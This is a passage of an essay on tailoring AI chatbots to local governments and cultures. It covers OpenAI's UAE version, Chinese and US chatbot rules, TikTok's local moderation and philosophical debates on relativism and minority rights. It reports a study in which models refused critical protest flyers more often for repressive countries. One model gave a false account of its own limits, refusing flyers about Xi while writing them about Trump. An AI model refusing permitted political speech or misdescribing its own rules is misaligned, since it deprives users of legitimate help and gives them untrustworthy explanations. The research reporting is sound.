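OpenAI's own example of localisation is a version of ChatGPT that it is testing for students in Estonia, which uses local curricula and teaching methods. Because this version is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for educational institutions, OpenAI probably guarantees the students only its red lines and merely recommends its other protections. There is no sign that Estonia wants to misuse this arrangement, but a less liberal government could buy the same one.

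### A version for the Emirati government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported a more troubling case. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, wrote that the company was working on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), tuned to the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. The chairman of its partner, the AI conglomerate G42, is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. OpenAI officials said the version was for the government's own use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but the parties were still working out the details.

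If the UAE got what it hoped for, OpenAI would have built a chatbot that promotes a government's political views. The company's promise about the balance of facts probably wouldn't prevent this, because a chatbot for civil servants isn't a consumer product. The red lines would still forbid officials from using the chatbot to hunt for dissidents or gay people, and one could argue that political messaging from a supposedly neutral assistant is manipulation. But OpenAI could answer that civil servants know whose chatbot they are using. The red lines don't define manipulation, and OpenAI decides what counts as manipulation.

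The chatbot would also affect people other than civil servants. Most residents of the UAE are foreign citizens, many of them labourers from South Asia. Suppose a Nepali builder complains that his employer stopped paying him after a strike, and an official asks the chatbot to summarise the case and draft a reply. If the model has learned to describe strikes as a threat to public order, the draft may treat the builder as the offender. A notice on the chatbot's answers wouldn't help him, because he would never see them.

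There is a reasonable case for much of the project. A government needs software that can handle its laws and its people's dialect, and few governments would want their staff to rely on a model that reflects another country's political outlook. But OpenAI has a financial reason to be accommodating. Albergotti reports that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and that Abu Dhabi might again be an important source of funding as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise another $50 billion. This doesn't show that money has influenced the design.

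OpenAI still planned to offer the global ChatGPT in the UAE, with restrictions where the law required them. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asks about gay rights might see a warning that the request violates the law. That is worse than the notice OpenAI described, which would explain what was missing from the answer. This warning could frighten the user, and it may be wrong, because a ban on promoting something doesn't necessarily forbid asking about it.

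### OpenAI's rules since February

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI promised not to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products. System messages are instructions that OpenAI adds to a conversation and users may not see. The promise rules out one way of secretly slanting answers, but it wouldn't cover the UAE version, which is for a government and relies on further training instead of hidden instructions.

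OpenAI then reorganised the whole Model Spec on 29 October around five values, which it introduces in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged. The limits on the consumer promises are in the same passage, so they are presumably unchanged too.

Some of the other changes could affect minorities. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of "applicable laws" when it explains the purpose of its highest-ranking rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports new guidance on following social norms. The guidance also allows the model to take a side when asked, but otherwise tells it to approach questions objectively. Attention to laws and norms will help a traveller who wants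 to avoid giving offence, but it could also lead the model to tell the student in Kazakhstan less. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, so he can't rely on the text to predict their answers.

### Government rules in China and the United States

China regulates the values of chatbots directly. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services for the public on the mainland. Article 4 requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that undermines national unity or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. It also requires them to prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health, but does not include sexual orientation.

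The government says it aims to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights while the industry grows. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, argued in its 2023 report on the internet that such rules build state censorship into chatbots.

A Chinese standards committee turned the requirements into tests in 2024. A model has to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer, which includes questions about ethnicity, history and sex. A company therefore can't comply by making its chatbot avoid the subject of minorities. The measures may protect minorities from other people's prejudice, but not from the state. If a Uyghur woman asks why the police detained her brother in Xinjiang, the ban on discrimination should stop the chatbot from insulting Uyghurs, but the rule on national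 unity gives the company a reason to withhold the evidence of mass detention, or to repeat the government's account that the camps were vocational training centres.

The United States has no comparable law for chatbots in general. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and neutral, without "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may include partisan judgements only if the user has asked for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts.

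Trump's stated reason for the order was accuracy. It cites an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, and those pictures are hard to defend as history. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, replied that the government was using its spending power to push companies to abandon their work against bias, and that this would make models less accurate.

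The order's idea of neutrality is disputed. It lists "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts that DEI brings into models. A transgender veteran who asks an agency's chatbot about discrimination in health care is asking about one of those concepts. The order doesn't forbid an answer, but a supplier that wants to keep its contract may prefer a model that answers briefly and cautiously, and the veteran couldn't tell whether the evidence or the contract was the reason for the caution.

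A Chinese company can't offer the public a chatbot that rejects the official values, while an American company can sell any model it likes to anyone except the federal government. But the US government is now also interested in models it doesn't buy. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the policy's premise speculative and contrasts it with models' reluctance to criticise repressive governments, a problem researchers had just documented.

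### TikTok's local rules

Social media companies faced the same pressures before chatbots existed. In September 2019 the Guardian published leaked moderation rules from TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. Some required moderators to suppress videos that mentioned the Tiananmen Square killings, Tibetan independence or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Rules for Turkey restricted criticism of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Homosexuality is legal in Turkey, but in the name of local values TikTok went further than the law and also restricted videos of same-sex couples holding hands and of campaigns for gay rights.

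TikTok replied that it had withdrawn the older rules in May 2019 and now relied on local moderators and local policies. This did not obviously address the Turkish case, where the rules had already been local. In December 2019, the German site netzpolitik.org reported that TikTok had also limited the audience for videos by disabled, fat and gay people, supposedly to protect them from bullying. The company called this a blunt, temporary measure that it had since dropped.

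Some restrictions outlasted these changes. In 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that TikTok was hiding search results for the word "gay" in several languages, including Russian and Arabic. TikTok said it had restricted some terms because of local laws and others because people used them to look for pornography. People could still add the hashtags to their videos, so they had no way of knowing that searches for those hashtags wouldn't show them. With a notice, they would at least have known to use another word.

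### Refusals to criticise repressive governments

A chatbot can follow a country's speech laws even where they don't apply. The evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study the Oversight Board published in July 2026. The Board is an independent body that rules on what Meta may remove from its platforms. Board member Nic Suzor and staff members Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver led the study.

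In March 2026, researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with requests about ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or hardly enforce them. For each place, the researchers chose four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. They sent each model seven requests about each target, five times each, in English and from Australia. Of the 14,000 requests, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. An automated classifier sorted these into refusals and answers, and its labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time on a sample.

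| Request | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| A justification of violence, or a satirical poem about it | 94% | 92% |

On average, the models were more than twice as likely to refuse to write a flyer or poem criticising authorities in the restrictive places. They generally refused flyers more often than poems. Refusal rates varied widely between models, and some models hardly refused at all. The report's text and one of its tables seem to swap the figures for Google's and DeepSeek's models, so it is safer not to compare those companies. All ten models are now out of date.

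When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive governments, usually because of the danger. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government and usually cited human rights concerns.

The Oversight Board concludes that models may be spreading restrictions on speech to countries where that speech is legal. An exile in Brisbane who makes a flyer for a protest against the Saudi government breaks no law. But the researchers began their request by placing the protest in the country concerned, for example "There is a protest in Saudi Arabia", and didn't tell the model that the user was in Australia. A model could reasonably have taken the user for someone in Riyadh, who might go to prison for the flyer. Caution would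 then make sense, though, as with the man in Niamey, a warning would be better than a refusal. A test in which the user explains that the protest is in Brisbane would give better evidence of restrictions crossing borders.

The law doesn't explain everything either. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, above one of the restrictive places. Perhaps the models had learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive. The researchers say they can't determine the causes, which could include biased training data, the companies' efforts to make models safe, and deliberate restrictions.

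Chatbots may also pick up a government's views without their makers intending it. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by scholars at American universities, published in *Nature* in May, which found that American models can absorb government influence from training text in other languages. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said that people don't generally consider it one, but when asked in Chinese, it said that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. Still, a Tibetan who reads only Chinese would get the answer closer to the official view, even from an American company that had no agreement with Beijing.

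The Oversight Board recommends that companies publish government requests that affect their models' answers, and tell users which country's restriction has shaped a response. Users can't rely on the models' own explanations instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, refused all five requests for a flyer about China's leader, Xi Jinping, and at least one refusal included the claim that it couldn't criticise any other political leader in this way. But it then produced all five flyers about Trump and all five about King Charles.

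OpenAI's promise to label omissions has a similar weakness. The company can label an answer it has cut to comply with a law, because it knows what it removed. But if a model omits something because its training data reflects a government's silence, the company has made no decision that it could disclose, and the user will see an unlabelled answer that looks ordinary.

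## Does respect for a culture require accepting its inequalities?

When TikTok restricted videos of same-sex couples in Turkey, it did so in the name of local values, and governments often give the same reason for changing what a chatbot tells people. It would be a good reason if respecting a culture meant accepting how it treats its own members. People who think so often rely on a short argument:

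1. Cultures disagree about what is harmful.
2. Nobody can judge these disagreements from outside all cultures, because everyone learned their standards in one.
3. Outsiders should therefore not impose their standards on another culture.

Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that cultures differ in their moral judgements. People often use it to defend normative relativism, the claim that a culture's own standards determine what is right or harmful within it. If normative relativism is true, it is not wrong for a chatbot to help enforce an inequality that local standards accept.

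### Does the argument work?

Cultures disagree about harm, but people disagree with their compatriots almost as much as with foreigners, so the divide between cultures is less clear than the argument requires. Some of the disagreement is about facts. Suppose a grandmother wants a girl's genitals cut because she believes it will make childbirth easier, and a midwife objects, having seen it make childbirth harder. Both want the girl to be safe, so medical evidence could settle their disagreement.

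Even when people really do differ about values, that doesn't show that every side is right. Brey (2007), in *Is Information Ethics Culture-Relative?*, looks at how attitudes to privacy, freedom of information and intellectual property vary between cultures, and still has to ask whether some principles hold everywhere. Research on chatbots can blur the distinction between describing different values and accepting them all as right. *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (2024) classes an answer as relativistic if it says that opinions vary with religion and culture and calls for respect for that variation, but a chatbot can report a norm without endorsing it.

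Everyone learns their standards from some culture, so if that disqualifies a foreign critic, it also disqualifies the elder who defends the custom. Many critics draw on several cultures at once, and it can be hard to say which one they are judging from. B. R. Ambedkar, a Dalit who studied in New York and London and later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, attacked caste in the name of liberty, equality and fraternity. He said he had taken these ideas from the Buddha, not from the French Revolution.

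A worse problem, which the British philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972), is that the conclusion contradicts the relativism behind it. "Outsiders should not impose their standards" is a rule for everyone, whatever their own culture teaches, but there can be no such rule if "right" only ever means "right for a particular society". A society that considers it a duty to conquer and convert its neighbours would be acting rightly by its own standards, and a relativist would have no grounds for objecting. Williams's example was human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. People move from saying that it was right for the Ashanti, meaning that the Ashanti approved of it, to saying that it was wrong for anyone else to interfere.

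A relativist can reply that non-interference is just a rule of our own society. But then it binds only us, and our society's other rules, including some against discrimination, may outweigh it. Or one can give up relativism and hold that everyone ought to be tolerant. Many people who use the argument probably believe this, and Williams's objection does not apply to this view. But anyone who thinks that tolerance is a value for everyone needs a further reason to deny that equality is one too.

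The word "impose" also covers very different acts, such as invading a country to change its marriage customs and merely criticising those customs. Declining to help enforce them is hardly imposing at all. A rule strong enough to forbid the invasion would not require a software company to tell wives to obey their husbands.

Williams later defended a limited relativism in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought there was little point in approving or disapproving of the life of a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai, because nobody today could live it. He did not apply this view to cultures that exist now, because they meet and affect one another. AI is one form of this contact, as when people in Niamey use a chatbot built in California.

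### The anthropologists' warning

A better argument for holding back is that powerful outsiders tend to misuse their power and to know little about the cultures they judge. In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the American Anthropological Association sent it a statement drafted mainly by Melville Herskovits. The association asked how the declaration could apply to all human beings if it expressed only the values of Western Europe and America. It argued that respecting individuals involves respecting their cultures, because people develop their personalities through culture, and that science had found no way to rank one culture above another. Western powers had ranked them anyway and used the ranking to justify ruling other peoples.

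Concern for women was often part of the justification for colonial rule. The historian Leila Ahmed, in *Women and Gender in Islam* (1992), describes how Lord Cromer, who ran Egypt for Britain until 1907, blamed the veil for holding the country back. But Cromer raised school fees, which kept girls out of school, and led a campaign in England against votes for women. A century earlier, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham had listed the subordination of wives among the customs of foreign peoples. But English women of his time lost their legal personhood when they married, as the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin notes in *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998).

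Outsiders with better motives can still misread what they see. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, writes about Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear a headscarf to school. They wanted to reassure conservative parents that school would not corrupt them, and to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw only a symbol of subordination. A ban would have taken away something these girls were using to win more freedom. (Other girls wore the scarf because their families made them, so nobody could tell from the scarf alone.)

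Nazi Germany, which the world had just fought, was an obvious difficulty for the 1947 statement. Herskovits and his colleagues suggested that when a government oppressed its citizens or attacked weaker peoples, its own people's underlying cultural values might be used to restrain it. Julian Steward, another anthropologist, complained in 1948 that this looked like a loophole for condemning Germany and that it undermined the rest of the statement. If anthropologists could appeal to a people's better values against its government in one case, they could do so in others.

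In 1999 the association adopted a new declaration on human rights. It kept the commitment to respecting differences between groups and between individuals, but stated that anthropologists have a responsibility to protest when a society denies its own members the chance to realise their humanity. Anthropology, the profession most closely associated with relativism, no longer treated culture as a defence for such denials.

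The warning about power still applies after this change, including to AI companies, a few of which now answer questions for people in almost every country. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar point about worldwide AI regulation, comparing rules made without the global South to the colonial habit of imposing customs. But if the danger comes from people who have power over others and don't listen to them, it also exists within countries. A husband can have that kind of power over his wife, and a majority can have it over a religious minority.

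### Okin and her critics

Political philosophers have argued for decades about weak groups that have still weaker members. The debate is usually called *Minorities within Minorities*, which is also the title of a book on the subject. It concerns minority cultures inside liberal states, so its conclusions don't automatically apply to whole countries, but marginalised people within a country are in much the same position as the weaker members of a minority culture.

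The best-known contribution is Okin's 1997 essay *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, in which she describes "a real tension" between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultures. She used "multiculturalism" to mean the policy of giving minority groups special rights, such as subsidies, guaranteed seats in parliament or exemptions from general laws, so that their ways of life would survive. A book of the same name followed in 1999 with fifteen replies.

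Okin's longer 1998 paper explains that she expected trouble because defending "the culture" affects women far more than men. Cultures are largely about home life, and minorities that want their own law usually want to control marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance. She cites a legal scholar's survey of minority customs in Britain. A few disputes had nothing to do with gender, such as whether Sikh men could ride motorcycles in turbans instead of helmets, but the great majority concerned matters such as forced marriage, polygamy and unequal divorce. Women or girls from the groups themselves had brought almost all of the court cases, so it was hard to accuse them of being feminists imposing foreign standards.

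Okin concluded that when a minority culture is more patriarchal than the majority around it, its women may have no clear interest in preserving it. They might be better off if it died out as its members joined the wider society or, preferably, if it changed. This upset many readers. In *Susan Okin Responds*, she denied that she wanted to eliminate any culture. She opposed giving groups special rights to preserve themselves, and expected a culture's survival to depend mostly on how people used their individual rights.

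The literary theorist Homi Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, agreed that group rights and feminism can conflict but objected to Okin's examples. She had relied heavily on criminal trials in which immigrants offered their culture as an excuse, so Hmong men appeared as kidnappers and Asian and Middle Eastern men as wife-killers. This made Western homes look fairly equal, although a British report had found that one woman in ten in London was assaulted by her partner in 1993. Feminists in Asia and the Middle East had also been campaigning on these issues since the 1920s. Bhabha has a point about the sample. Someone who knew Britain only from its murder trials would misunderstand British culture, and a language model that learned about the Hmong mostly from crime reports would have a similarly distorted picture of them.

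Parekh condemned forced marriage and clitoridectomy on children as firmly as Okin did. However, he thought outsiders should demand respect for certain basic rights "but go no further". Beyond the clear cases, inequality is hard to measure. In some societies, a woman has low status when young and considerable authority as a grandmother. A community that outsiders constantly criticise may also unite against them and delay reforms it would otherwise have made.

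Parekh and Okin disagreed most about women who accept their own unequal status. Parekh called it patronising to describe such women as indoctrinated, but added that they often are brainwashed. Okin pointed out that this was a blunter way of saying the same thing. She proposed listening especially to young women, because older women have often gained status by following the rules and teaching them to others. This is sensible advice for gathering evidence, but it doesn't settle what to do if young women disagree with one another, as they did about headscarves.

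Other critics thought Okin had overlooked the minority group's own position. Sassen, in *Culture Beyond Gender*, observed that both men and women in a minority may be oppressed, and that reducing the persecution might reduce the demand for group rights. Herr, in *A Third World Feminist Defense of Multiculturalism*, argues that people draw on moral ideals learned in their own culture to make meaningful choices, so a woman whose culture disappears may lose the means to criticise it. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression*, adds that it matters who carries out the reform. Reducing the power of Jewish religious leaders over Jewish marriages in Israel is different from having a mostly Jewish legislature rewrite the family law of the country's Muslim citizens. The second change might help Muslim women, but they would have good reasons to distrust the people making it.

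These replies show that an outsider can be right that a custom is unequal and still make the inequality worse, but none of them shows that a woman has a duty to obey the custom.

### Protection from outsiders and restrictions on members

Will Kymlicka, Okin's main target, had tried to show that minority rights and individual freedom are compatible. He recalled in the Carnegie Council's *A Conversation with Will Kymlicka on the Challenges of Multiculturalism* (2014) that he once heard Charles Taylor and Ronald Dworkin, two philosophers he admired, agree that liberal equality ruled out collective rights for Canada's Québécois and Aboriginal peoples. This disturbed him because he thought such rights were fundamental to the country.

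His solution was that people need a culture in order to be free, since it gives them options and makes the options mean something. A majority gets this without effort, while a minority may lose its language or land because the majority outvotes and outbids it. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka therefore separated two things that a group might ask for:

- External protections limit what the larger society can do to the group, for example by guaranteeing schools in its language or stopping outsiders from buying its land.
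- Internal restrictions limit what the group's own members can do, for example by punishing people who leave its religion or preventing women from voting.

Kymlicka argued that liberals should support external protections where they make groups more equal, and should reject internal restrictions. He did not think this entitled a state to force liberal rules on indigenous peoples and other national minorities.

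The man in Niamey who wants to live with his boyfriend is a test case. Niger is a country, not a minority within one, but foreign AI companies are far richer than most of its institutions and answer to almost nobody there. An external protection would limit what these companies can do to Nigeriens. It might require a chatbot to work in Hausa and Zarma, or stop a company from exporting people's conversations. A rule that the chatbot must refuse him relationship advice is an internal restriction, because it limits what a Nigerien can do, and Kymlicka's theory gives the company no reason to adopt it. The government could present the rule as an external protection that keeps out foreign ideas about sex. But the man raised the question himself, after two years with his boyfriend, so the idea of the relationship did not come from the chatbot.

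Other cases are harder, because the same rule can protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members. Some Native American tribes own their land in common. This protects them from losing it, as happened in the late nineteenth century, when the US government divided reservations into private plots and white buyers soon acquired much of the land. Kymlicka admits that common ownership makes borrowing harder for members, who have less property to offer as security, but treats this as a by-product. The legal scholar Janet Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, replies that most members then have no land of their own to sell. A poor member can't sell up and start again elsewhere, and this helps to keep the tribe together. Halley argues that the distinction between protections and restrictions depends too much on what a group intends, because cultures constrain people through habits that nobody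 chose as restrictions. She extends the point to children, whom every culture shapes before they can agree to it.

Okin objected that Kymlicka overlooked restrictions imposed within the family. He would notice a law that kept girls out of school, but not a family that took its daughter out to look after her brothers. Virtually no culture, minority or majority, would pass his test against sex discrimination if he applied it inside the home. Okin wrote that a girl's place within her culture matters at least as much to her self-respect as whether the culture survives.

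This weakens the distinction as a way of deciding which groups deserve rights, but it is still useful for examining one rule at a time. When someone proposes a local rule for a chatbot, we can ask whose behaviour it limits. A rule that limits the company's behaviour may be a protection, but one that limits what the community's daughters can do still restricts them, even if its supporters call it sovereignty.

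### The freedom to leave

Chandran Kukathas, another liberal philosopher, took a different view in *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992). He would give minority groups no special rights or subsidies but leave them alone, even if they treated their members illiberally. He held that a way of life is legitimate if the people in it are prepared to go along with it, and that they must be free to leave. He didn't think everyone has to value individual choice, and saw no reason to impose that value on cultures that don't share it.

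This has advantages. A small religious community would not have to satisfy officials who dislike it, and the state would have fewer excuses to interfere with unpopular people. It also takes members' own decisions seriously, since a woman who stays in a strict convent may know exactly what she is giving up.

Okin replied that going along with something is weak evidence of consent if a person has little power and has been told since birth that she is inferior. Kukathas had used a similar point against group rights, warning that a group's elite may not speak for its masses, and Okin thought he should have applied it to men and women. Kukathas held that a court should annul a forced marriage if the bride appealed to it, but that immigrant communities were entitled to try to live by their ways. To Okin, this meant that parents could force a daughter to marry if they could get away with it.

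Okin describes an Iraqi immigrant in the American Midwest who had married off his daughters, aged 13 and 14, to two men in their late twenties. The authorities found out in 1996 only because one girl ran away and her father asked the police to find her. He was astonished when they arrested him.

In a later paper, *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), Okin examined the right to leave. Girls in strict groups often receive less schooling than boys, marry earlier and grow up believing that a good woman stays, so those with most reason to leave may be least able to. The pattern varies; among ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, as Okin noted in her 1998 paper, boys study almost nothing but religion and girls receive the broader education. Leaving can also mean losing one's parents, children and faith. A right to leave doesn't give a woman who loves her religion the equal divorce she wants within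 it.

In *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001), Kukathas agreed with Okin that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension, which some of her other critics had denied, but he still defended toleration. His position is strongest where people can easily leave their group. He said that real freedom to leave depends on a wider society open to people who want to join it. A person who rejects a village's customs may find such a society in the nearest city, but leaving a country to escape its laws requires a visa from another country.

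### Caught between the group and the state

In *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001), the legal theorist Ayelet Shachar rejects the idea that a woman must choose between her culture and her rights. A state that lets a group govern itself may protect the group while exposing some of its members to injustice. Shachar calls this the paradox of multicultural vulnerability.

One of her examples is Julia Martinez, a member of the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American people in New Mexico. She married a Navajo man, and their children grew up in the pueblo. Its rules accepted as members the children of men who married outsiders, but not the children of women who did. Her children therefore could not vote there and had no right to remain in the family home after her death. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that the pueblo was immune from her lawsuit. Native Americans had good reasons to want that immunity,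 given how the United States had treated them, but it harmed Martinez. Halley points out that the rule also pressed young women to marry within the pueblo, because their children would be penalised if they married out.

Shachar proposes dividing authority between the group and the state. In family law, for example, a religious court might decide whether a couple is married under religious law, while a civil court divides the property. If one authority doesn't offer a member a fair remedy, she could take that part of her case to the other. Both would then have a reason to treat women better, because otherwise they could lose authority over them.

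Shachar's scheme is difficult to apply because the parts of a divorce affect each other. Under Orthodox Jewish law, a wife needs her husband's consent to a religious divorce, and some husbands refuse it until their wives give up the house. A civil court can award her the house, but it can't free her to remarry in a synagogue. New York responded in 1983 by requiring a spouse who seeks a civil divorce to remove any barriers to the other's remarriage. This can help a wife whose husband files for the civil divorce, but not one who has to file herself. The scheme also relies on the state being a fair alternative, which it may not be for a Muslim woman if the state is hostile to Muslims.

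Shachar's proposal is useful for a chatbot because it doesn't require people to choose between their religious community and their civil rights. If a woman asks how to divorce, the chatbot could explain what her religious court requires, what civil law offers her and how each affects the other. Mentioning only the religious rules would treat her as nothing but a member of her group, while telling her to ignore them might leave her unable to remarry within her community.

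### Whose account of the culture?

All of these proposals assume that somebody can say what a culture's norms are. The Indian-born philosopher Uma Narayan questions this in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997). She argues that cultures change constantly and that their members disagree about them, though people often think of cultures as separate packages, each centred on a few ancient customs. The description of "the culture" that outsiders hear is often one faction's account.

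Sati, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre, is Narayan's best example. Most Hindu communities never practised it. British officials deciding whether to ban it asked religious scholars what the scriptures required, and Indian defenders and critics of the practice also argued from scripture. Colonial critics and religious conservatives disagreed about whether sati was good, but by debating it this way, both helped make a custom of some groups in some regions seem typical of Indian tradition as a whole.

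Narayan also describes how people selectively label changes as Western. Many families in India came to accept later marriage and longer schooling for girls, along with cars and televisions, without feeling any less Indian. But when women demanded changes that threatened men's authority, opponents called them Western. Narayan writes that her own feminism began at home, with her mother's unhappiness in her husband's family, before she knew anything about Western feminism.

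Human rights campaigners meet the same tactic. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Council, an activist said that communities reject human rights as an alien idea, and that campaigners should ask "who speaks for culture". The activist also said that campaigners who ignored culture would have no influence, but that norms could change. Santa Clara's did in 2012, when the pueblo's members voted to change the rule on membership, more than thirty years after Martinez lost her case.

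Narayan's argument undermines the idea that outsiders must choose between a culture and its critics, because the critics are part of the culture. It doesn't show that the critics are numerous or right. Some customs have overwhelming support, and some reformers want to make their society less equal. How to find out who supports a norm, and who should decide whether to challenge it, is a separate question. Whether a custom is authentic or foreign doesn't determine whether it is good. Narayan would judge it by what it does to people, a judgment that relativists argue outsiders can't make.

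### Culture as an excuse in AI governance

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong applied these concerns to AI in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020). Wong warns that bad actors can use deference to local culture to ignore or even justify violations of important values. They can claim that the culture lacks the value, for instance that people there don't care about privacy, or that it has a conflicting value, such as approval of state intervention.

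Suppose a ministry wants to install face-recognition cameras in a district where most people belong to a religious minority. If the ministry says that nobody there expects privacy, one can check this by looking at how residents behave. People who lower their voices near a policeman or delete messages before a checkpoint evidently care about privacy. If the ministry says that the public values order, that may be true, but it isn't enough to justify the cameras. People can value order without wanting this much surveillance, and the residents being watched may not be the people who feel safer.

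A common response is to appeal to human rights, which are supposed to hold everywhere. Wong doesn't reject this, but complains that its supporters in AI governance had neglected culture, which human-rights theorists had long discussed. An account of rights is incomplete if it doesn't explain what role culture should play, even if the answer is none. An approach that ignores local values also may not work well outside the West. Coeckelbergh (2025), discussing Wong's argument in a paper on global AI ethics, adds that some cultures may not give individual rights as much importance as the community, but agrees that cultural differences alone are no excuse. Wong's later *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights* (2025) still lists open questions about how rights and local norms fit together.

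According to the Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996), governments accused of slavery, genocide or arbitrary killing usually deny the facts rather than defend the practices as part of their culture. Culture matters more beyond these core prohibitions, where disagreements are often about which values should come first. Coeckelbergh gives the example of individual privacy in Europe and collective harmony in East Asia. The contrast may help a designer notice an assumption, but it is also the kind of package that Narayan warns about, since many Koreans want privacy and many Germans want harmony.

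Coeckelbergh prefers to seek common ground through dialogue between cultures and to let people interpret shared principles differently. This approach would allow more variety than a fixed code, though he doubts it can succeed while governments treat AI as a contest between nations. It also has the weakness Okin found in group rights. If each culture sends the people who already speak for it, they may agree on a principle that suits them all but does not improve their daughters' position.

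The same value can reflect a real cultural difference in one case and be an excuse in another. In many families, a sick woman expects her children to hear the diagnosis with her, or even before her, and would feel abandoned if the doctor insisted on seeing her alone. A medical chatbot could let her share her results with her son and change her mind later. The ministry could also say its cameras reflect a culture that puts the community before the individual, but nobody in the district can switch them off.

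## Can human rights set a minimum that holds everywhere?

However the ministry defends its cameras, people in the district can reply that everyone has a right to privacy. A rights floor would let them make the same reply to an AI company. It is a minimum set of protections that local values may add to but not override. Above the floor, a chatbot could follow local custom on greetings, food and humour. But no law or custom would entitle an official to use it to draw up a list of gay men to arrest. (OpenAI's red lines are one company's attempt at such a floor.)

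A human rights minimum works best against persecution. It helps less with disputes over insult, modesty and family life, and governments still disagree about whether human rights cover sexuality at all.

### The case for building on rights

Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) begin *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* by criticising their own field, in which researchers who try to make AI fairer mostly work in Western institutions and seldom state the values they are using. Correcting a bias always depends on some view of what is fair, and people elsewhere can't contest that view if researchers don't state it.

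Prabhakaran and colleagues propose human rights as the explicit standard, because people with different moral beliefs can accept the same rights for different reasons. A Confucian and a Muslim may both reject torture without agreeing on why it is wrong. They cite work that finds support for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and point out that indigenous movements and Arab Spring protesters claimed these rights for themselves.

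Human rights are a body of law, but Prabhakaran and colleagues also treat them as moral claims and as a social movement. A government can avoid a treaty's legal obligations by refusing to sign it, but the moral claim still applies. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept the criticism that rights leave out much of ethics, including some questions about the distribution of wealth, and they consider respect for rights necessary but not sufficient for ethical AI.

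A minimum based on human rights would correct a bias in fairness research, which has concentrated on race and gender because it draws heavily on American civil-rights law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also forbids discrimination by religion, language and birth. United Nations experts interpret "birth" in the related treaty on economic and social rights to include caste, which the best-known American bias test omits.

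### What the texts require

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration in December 1948, with 48 countries in favour, none against and eight abstaining. It is not a treaty, but two covenants of 1966 turned most of it into binding law for the states that join them. Article 27 protects culture too, by giving everyone the right to take part in the cultural life of the community. Article 29 allows laws to limit rights in order to meet the just requirements of "morality, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society". A government that wants to ban something for offending local values will usually rely on the word "morality".

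Governments argued about culture again at a world conference in Vienna, and reached a compromise in paragraph 5 of the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993). Under it, countries' particularities and their historical, cultural and religious backgrounds "must be borne in mind", but states have a duty to protect all human rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems". The natural reading is that culture may affect how a state protects a right but not whether it does. For example, a hospital could offer separate wards for women because many want them, but it couldn't turn women away.

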